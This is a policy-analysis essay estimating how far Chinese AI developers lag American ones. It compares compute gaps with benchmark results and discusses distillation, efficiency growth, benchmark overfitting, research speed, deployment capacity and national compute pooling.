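Distillation, training on a stronger model's outputs, is the follower's best chance of saving more compute than the leader does. The leader has already spent the compute to train the stronger model, and the follower needs relatively little of its output. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used to pre-train V3. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected around 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each.

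The smaller models in DeepSeek's experiment came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table gives their scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), a larger set of competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
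| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 69 percent on GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. A developer that tested only on MATH would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability it had transferred.

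Broader evidence suggests smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training process, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time. But the mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge, and compute doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to tokens or parameters.

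Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A developer still needs its own reinforcement learning to match a leading model across many kinds of task, and leaders can keep their best models private. Some followers seem to use distillation on a large scale. Osmonbekov reports that in September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of training on American models' outputs. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

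### How distillation changes the lag

If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor *s*, the gap it has to make up is *R* divided by *s*:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln R + d \ln a - \ln s}{\ln g + \ln a}.$$

With no delay in methods, a threefold saving shortens the lag for a tenfold compute gap from 11 months to about half a year. With the same saving and a half-year delay, the lag is eight months. A tenfold saving with no delay would remove the lag.

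If *s* is larger than that, the formula wrongly puts the follower ahead. Distillation helps a small model approach its teacher, but as Epoch AI pointed out in its February essay, it doesn't give a developer abilities beyond those of the largest model anyone has trained. The follower also has to wait until it can use the teacher. *s* therefore represents a saving on catching up, not a general gain in efficiency.

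Researchers have barely measured *d* or *s*, so an analyst can choose values that fit almost any observed lag. Suppose tests show a follower six months behind a leader that has ten times its compute. The table gives the saving from distillation that would make the formula produce that six-month lag, assuming compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

| Delay in methods | Saving needed if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Saving needed if efficiency grows 10-fold a year |
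|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 12 months | 8.2 | 15 |

Most of these combinations are believable, so a match with the observed lag is weak evidence for any one of them. For the comparison to test anything, an analyst should choose the values, with ranges, before looking at how the models perform.

### The objection to a single efficiency number

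All these formulas treat *a* as one number that applies to every developer and task. The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers suggest that no such number exists. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design and increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but they have a constant twofold advantage when measured against ordinary Transformers.

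If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, and nobody finds any new methods, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is where the leader was 20 months ago. An analyst who measured efficiency against LSTMs would set *a* to 1.63 and get a lag of under 15 months. That estimate is five months too short because it counts the growth in compute twice, once directly and once as an apparent gain in efficiency.

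The amount of double counting is uncertain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates that mixture-of-experts designs reduce the compute needed 7-fold at 10²² FLOP or 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, and that the saving grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues instead assume a constant twofold saving. Other gains, such as those from filtering data, may shrink with scale.

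Efficiency gains also differ by task. Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed on MMLU-Pro 7.5-fold from early 2023 to late 2024, but 11-fold on a mathematics benchmark. Some improvements also have no obvious equivalent in compute. For example, no amount of extra pre-training would have enabled a text-only model to process images.

If the objection is right, the analyst can still use the weighted average, because for any *a* above 1 it lies between the delay in methods and the raw compute lag. With a tenfold compute gap and a half-year delay in methods, that range is 6 to 18 months. An improvement that works only at the leader's scale doesn't push the lag above the upper limit, because the follower can still match what the leader could do when it had the same compute. Distillation can push the lag below the lower limit, but only for abilities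 the follower can learn from a model it has access to.

To narrow the range, an analyst needs an *a* measured against recent methods, at about the follower's scale and on the tasks in question. Patel and Han's 1.57 only partly meets the first condition, because its baseline is from 2019, and it comes from runs several hundred thousand times smaller than V3's. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress, and Forethought cites suggestive evidence that it works much better on large models than on small ones. But Forethought knows of no study that cleanly measures how the compute saved by reinforcement learning changes with scale.

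## Comparing compute leads with what models can do

Measured by training compute, the leading Chinese developers are one and a half to more than three years behind the leading American ones. On tests of finished models, they are usually four to eight months behind. Both figures are look-back lags, which measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. Analysts disagree about why the two lags differ and which matters more.

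### How far behind Chinese models are on tests

Epoch AI compares models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can rank models tested on different benchmarks. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A 20-point gap therefore corresponds to a little under 14 months of progress by American developers.

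For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and measured how long ago an American model had first surpassed it. Up to December 2025, this lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

Evaluators found similar lags in 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes similar results for cyber skills from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) covers open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese models.

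In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) measured Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the ECI and on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The second index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems.

| Test | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, average for 2023–2025 | Best Chinese model | 7 months |
| ECI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months |
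| CAISI's tests, spring 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI's tests, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's cyber tests, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1–3 months |
| ECI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4–6 months |
| ECI for cyber skills, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Some of these figures slightly understate the followers' lag because they compare release dates. Between Chinese model releases, the lag grows by a day every day. Epoch AI's seven-month average includes this added lag.

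The compute lags are much longer. Pilz and Khan's tenfold gap between the top five developers' fleets converts to 20 months. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out at least 37 months after the leaders first used as much training compute. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on as many tokens as V4-Pro, K3's pre-training took about as much compute as GPT-4, which was 40 months old when K3 came out. Dan Wang's Freedom Frequency essay gives a lead of six to nine months and seven times the compute. The world's chip stock triples each year, and at that rate a sevenfold gap equals 21 months.

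### Very large runs that gained little

Part of the mismatch comes from comparing followers with the leaders' largest training runs instead of their best models. Epoch AI's data includes both training compute and ECI scores for some models from 2025.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | February | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
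| Grok 4 | July | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI's open model) | August | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | August | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-5 but scored lower, and Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much as R1 but scored about the same. The comparison with R1 is partly unfair because R1 reasons step by step, and Epoch AI lists no reasoning setting for the Grok 3 version it tested. Epoch AI thinks both Grok models were probably inefficient for their size, and guesses that ByteDance's Doubao-pro was too.

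Kimi K2 Thinking's lag depends heavily on the comparison used. Measured from its own release date, it was 40 to 45 months behind Grok 4 in training compute and 24 to 27 months behind GPT-5. On the ECI, it scored five points below GPT-5, which is equivalent to three or four months of progress. Since it also came out three months after GPT-5, it was six or seven months behind on that measure.

Leaving out Grok 4 therefore cuts the mismatch by about half, to about a year and a half. That remainder is very uncertain because Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 is speculative and could be wrong by a factor of 30. But the 20-month gap between fleets does not depend on GPT-5, and it is also far longer than the lag on tests.

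### Methods that reach followers quickly

A follower can train with today's methods even if it uses only as much compute as leading developers did years ago. The effective-compute formula accounts for this, which considerably shortens Kimi K2 Thinking's lag. The last two compute rows below assume that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

| Basis for Kimi K2 Thinking's lag | Lag |
|---|---|
| Compute, against Grok 4 | 40–45 months |
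| Compute, against GPT-5 | 24–27 months |
| Effective compute, against GPT-5, if efficiency triples each year | 14 months |
| Effective compute, against GPT-5, if efficiency grows tenfold each year | 10 months |
| ECI | 6–7 months |

These rows assume that the Chinese developer learns new methods as soon as the American ones do. The AI Futures Project argues that something close to this happens, because developers hire each other's researchers, read each other's papers and study each other's models. It thinks this is why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other.

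Chinese developers might also be more efficient than American ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues against this and attributes most claims of superior efficiency to errors in counting chips. Epoch AI's data has one pair of models with almost the same compute and release date, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the Chinese model scored nearly six points higher. One pair is weak evidence, especially since OpenAI was giving gpt-oss away and had no reason to put its best methods into it.

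Distillation could explain the remaining difference of a few months. A three- to sixfold saving in compute would reduce the formula's estimate from 10 to 14 months to the observed six or seven, and Epoch AI considers a several-fold saving plausible. But nobody has measured the saving for this model, so distillation is only a possible explanation.

Copying a better training method should help a model with most tasks, whereas distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, helps most with the skills those answers contain. Kimi K3's skills look uneven, as distillation could make them. It rivals the best American models at programming, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest American models in cyber skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests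 distillation as a possible reason. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot put more of its training into programming.

A better test may come soon. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightens its limits on both chips and distillation. Because both limits are arriving together, a general slowdown would not show which was responsible, but differences between developers might. Losing rented chips would mainly hurt companies that depend on them, such as Moonshot, while a block on distillation would hurt every developer that relied on it, regardless of how many chips it had.

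### Compute that goes to experiments and users

Leading developers use most of their compute for things other than the final training run of the model they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, and final runs are a small part of R&D. A follower with a tenth of the chips could therefore match a leader's final run by giving its own run a larger share of its compute.

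If followers did this, the gap between final runs would be much smaller than the gap between fleets or budgets. Denain and Wu's spending figures show only a modest difference of this kind, equal to about two months of OpenAI's lead over Z.ai and six or seven months of its lead over MiniMax. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 show the opposite pattern, since their training runs lag by more than the 20 months that separate the fleets.

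This explanation helps show why a company with few chips can produce a competitive model at all. It explains little about why the model needs so much less compute than its rivals needed a few years earlier. One could answer that the leaders' experiments made the savings possible, and that followers get the results without paying for the experiments. That argument is stronger, but it is about copied methods and relies on the same evidence.

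### Benchmarks that flatter followers

Chinese models tend to do best on well-known public tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 cover several public tests and PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI wrote. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
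| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (programming, unpublished) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old at the time. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

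One possible reason is that developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, an essay on the gap between Chinese models' scores and their usefulness, suggests that these models may generalize less well to unseen tasks. Another possible reason is that the public science and mathematics tests have become too easy. When every model scores above 90 percent, a better model can't score much higher than the rest. PortBench is both harder and unpublished, so its results can't separate the two reasons. New questions of the same kind and difficulty as an old public test could separate them, because only a model that had learned the old questions would score much worse on the new ones.

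Either way, the effect seems to be a few months. DeepSeek put its own V4 models three to six months behind in reasoning, and CAISI put V4-Pro eight months behind overall. Kimi K3's gap is about three months longer on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI's six-month estimate for GLM-5.2 already includes PortBench. Clark adds that AISI measured a somewhat longer gap on cyber tasks with many steps, so tests of long tasks could raise these figures further.

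Tests also miss the leaders' unreleased models. Anthropic's employees had a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. According to scaling01, American developers' more thorough safety testing could add another month to the true lag. Corrections like these might raise the lag on tests to about a year, but not to the two or three years that separate the training runs.

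### Anthropic and OpenAI as a second test

Exports and smuggling do not complicate comparisons between American developers, which have access to the same chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had an estimated 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic, a lead of about three months. In July 2026, however, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Claude Fable 5, also ranked first in November.

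Anthropic's compute grew very quickly over this period. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) still contrasted Anthropic's spending discipline with OpenAI's ferocious spending. By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion on compute, and OpenAI was spending at most about 1.4 times as much.

That growth came too late to explain the change in rank. If OpenAI's spending rises through 2026 at its usual threefold annual rate, about $18 billion of the $50 billion it planned for the year falls in the first half, when Anthropic spent $8.9 billion. On that assumption, OpenAI was still spending twice as much as Anthropic when Fable 5 came out in June. Mythos Preview is even older, and by scaling01's estimate it would score about 161 on the ECI, slightly above Fable 5.

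This counts only a little against compute as a measure, because the lead it predicted was so short. Given the uncertainty in the fleet estimates, that lead could have been anywhere from zero to seven months. Anthropic also put a larger share of its 2025 compute into R&D (60 percent, against about half for OpenAI), and applying those shares to the two fleets leaves OpenAI less than two months ahead. Ordinary setbacks can delay a developer by more than that. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026.

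A developer can also choose how much of its compute to use for one model. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while the guesses about Mythos imply a very large training run for a company of Anthropic's size. If those guesses are right, Anthropic trained a bigger model than OpenAI did, despite having fewer chips.

Growth rates predicted the direction of change better than fleet sizes did. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's, and scaling01 finds Anthropic's public models improving by 18 points a year on the ECI and OpenAI's by 14. Two companies are too few to establish a general rule, and Anthropic's scores may have risen faster for other reasons.

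### Whether the mismatch makes compute a poor guide

Recent experience suggests that Chinese developers will match today's best models much sooner than a 20-month compute lead would imply. Using ECI trends, scaling01 projects that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview nine to 11 months after its release, between late December 2026 and March 2027. For a government that wants to know when a dangerous ability will become widely available, that projection is more useful than the compute lead.

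Compute has still predicted which country is ahead. On the ECI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. But compute has poorly predicted the size of the lead, and has not predicted changes in it very well either. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute has grown somewhat while the lag in ability has stayed roughly constant. AISI's cyber tests showed the lag shrinking, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. However, Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as saying that the gap may be widening.

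Defenders of the measure mostly accept that it does not predict the lag between two released models. They argue that compute matters for the speed of future research and the amount of AI a country can use.

### Research speed

Parrack argues that the United States has enough of a lead to "pace" AI, meaning to run frontier research below its maximum speed for the sake of safety. The country's real advantage, in Parrack's view, is a multiyear lead in compute rather than a lead of a few months in R&D. A rival can erase the R&D lead overnight by stealing a model's weights or distilling it, but chips are much harder to copy.

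Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times faster when their models are equally capable. The gain is smaller than the ratio because research does not divide neatly into parallel pieces. The two numbers imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute:

$$3.5^{\,0.51} \approx 1.9.$$

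With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for R&D compute, American research would be 1.8 times as fast, so the estimate is in line with other models of research. The compute ratio is more doubtful. If Pilz and Khan's tenfold gap is right, the exponent used in the original estimate would make American research more than three times as fast.

Parrack's policy argument follows from the ratio. With equally good researchers, the American developer could match its rival's research speed using 29 percent of its compute. If it used 57 percent, twice its rival's total, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast and could use the rest for safety and security. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar argument about safety rules, estimating that they would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training, which would cut a tenfold advantage to about 9.8. At 4.5-fold annual growth, that is a loss of about five days.

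The steady lag is a serious problem for this view. If American research were 1.9 times faster and nothing leaked, Chinese developers would need a year to make the progress that American developers make in about six months. The lag would then grow by nearly six months every year, but it has stayed steady. Parrack can answer that the advantage is real but is lost through distillation and theft, which is why the article argues for giving developers time to improve their security. The advantage should also increase as models do more of the research, since compute then supplies researchers as well as experiments. Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap in ability even if the compute ratio stays the same.

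Talent could offset part of a compute advantage. The AI Futures Project doubts that China has more talent, and argues that a two- to fourfold advantage would hardly matter. It cites its own model, where having 1,000 times as many top researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold. But if the same relationship holds for smaller increases, four times the talent would make research 1.9 times faster, enough to cancel all of Parrack's compute advantage.

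### Deploying models

In RAND's commentary, Lennart Heim argues that a comparison of single models misses most of what compute is for. A country with more chips can support more frontier companies, train more models at once and run far more copies of them. Heim describes these copies as virtual employees and gives the United States roughly ten times as many as China. (The commentary's own chart shows 77 percent of the world's compute in the United States and 12 percent in China, which is a ratio of about six.)

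Heim expected China to match American models during 2025 and did not think this would weaken the argument. China did not match them on the ECI, where no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, by the end of the year. Heim also expected chip shortages to matter more as training clusters grow, because matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 Huawei chips.

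Parrack reaches a similar conclusion about deployment and treats a ninefold advantage in AI workers as "something of a floor". If China put half its compute into R&D and one American developer matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units of compute left for deployment and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American developers each matched it, the ratio would be 14 to 1.

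The gap may be smaller than ninefold, however, because Pilz and Khan's tenfold gap is only 6.2-fold when measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more for serving users. It could also be larger, because scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than American models and so needs more computing for each task.

A better reply to Heim is that a country can have the capacity to deploy AI without deploying it well. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as accepting a lag of one or two years in models while moving faster to put AI into factories, robots and weapons. Chip counts don't measure which country gets more use out of its chips.

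### Pooling a country's compute

A country with more compute than its rivals also may not have the largest project. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China stays within three to six months of the United States by putting two-thirds of its chips into one project.

More recent estimates suggest that this could work. Two-thirds of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Without the chips rented abroad, the pool would be about 1.2 million, the same as Anthropic's fleet. American fleets have grown since then. In Pilz and Khan's projection, the top five Chinese developers together would have half as much compute as the average American developer in the top five. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is a lag of six months, compared with 20 months for the average Chinese developer on its own.

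The scenario's lag of three to six months is close to what evaluators measure today, but this does not confirm its reasoning. In the scenario, the lag is short because China pools its compute, which in reality is still divided among separate developers. If copied methods and distillation already keep the lag this short, pooling could shorten it further.

Pooling would be difficult in practice. The chips vary in type and are spread across many sites, while a large training run works best with similar chips close together. Even the Ulanqab site is far smaller than Colossus 2. The AI Futures Project calls its assumption of fast and nearly complete pooling conservative, meaning generous to China. American companies could also merge their efforts. China could match the largest American project by pooling, but this would take chips away from other developers and their users, leaving even less compute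 for the wide deployment that Heim considers the real advantage.
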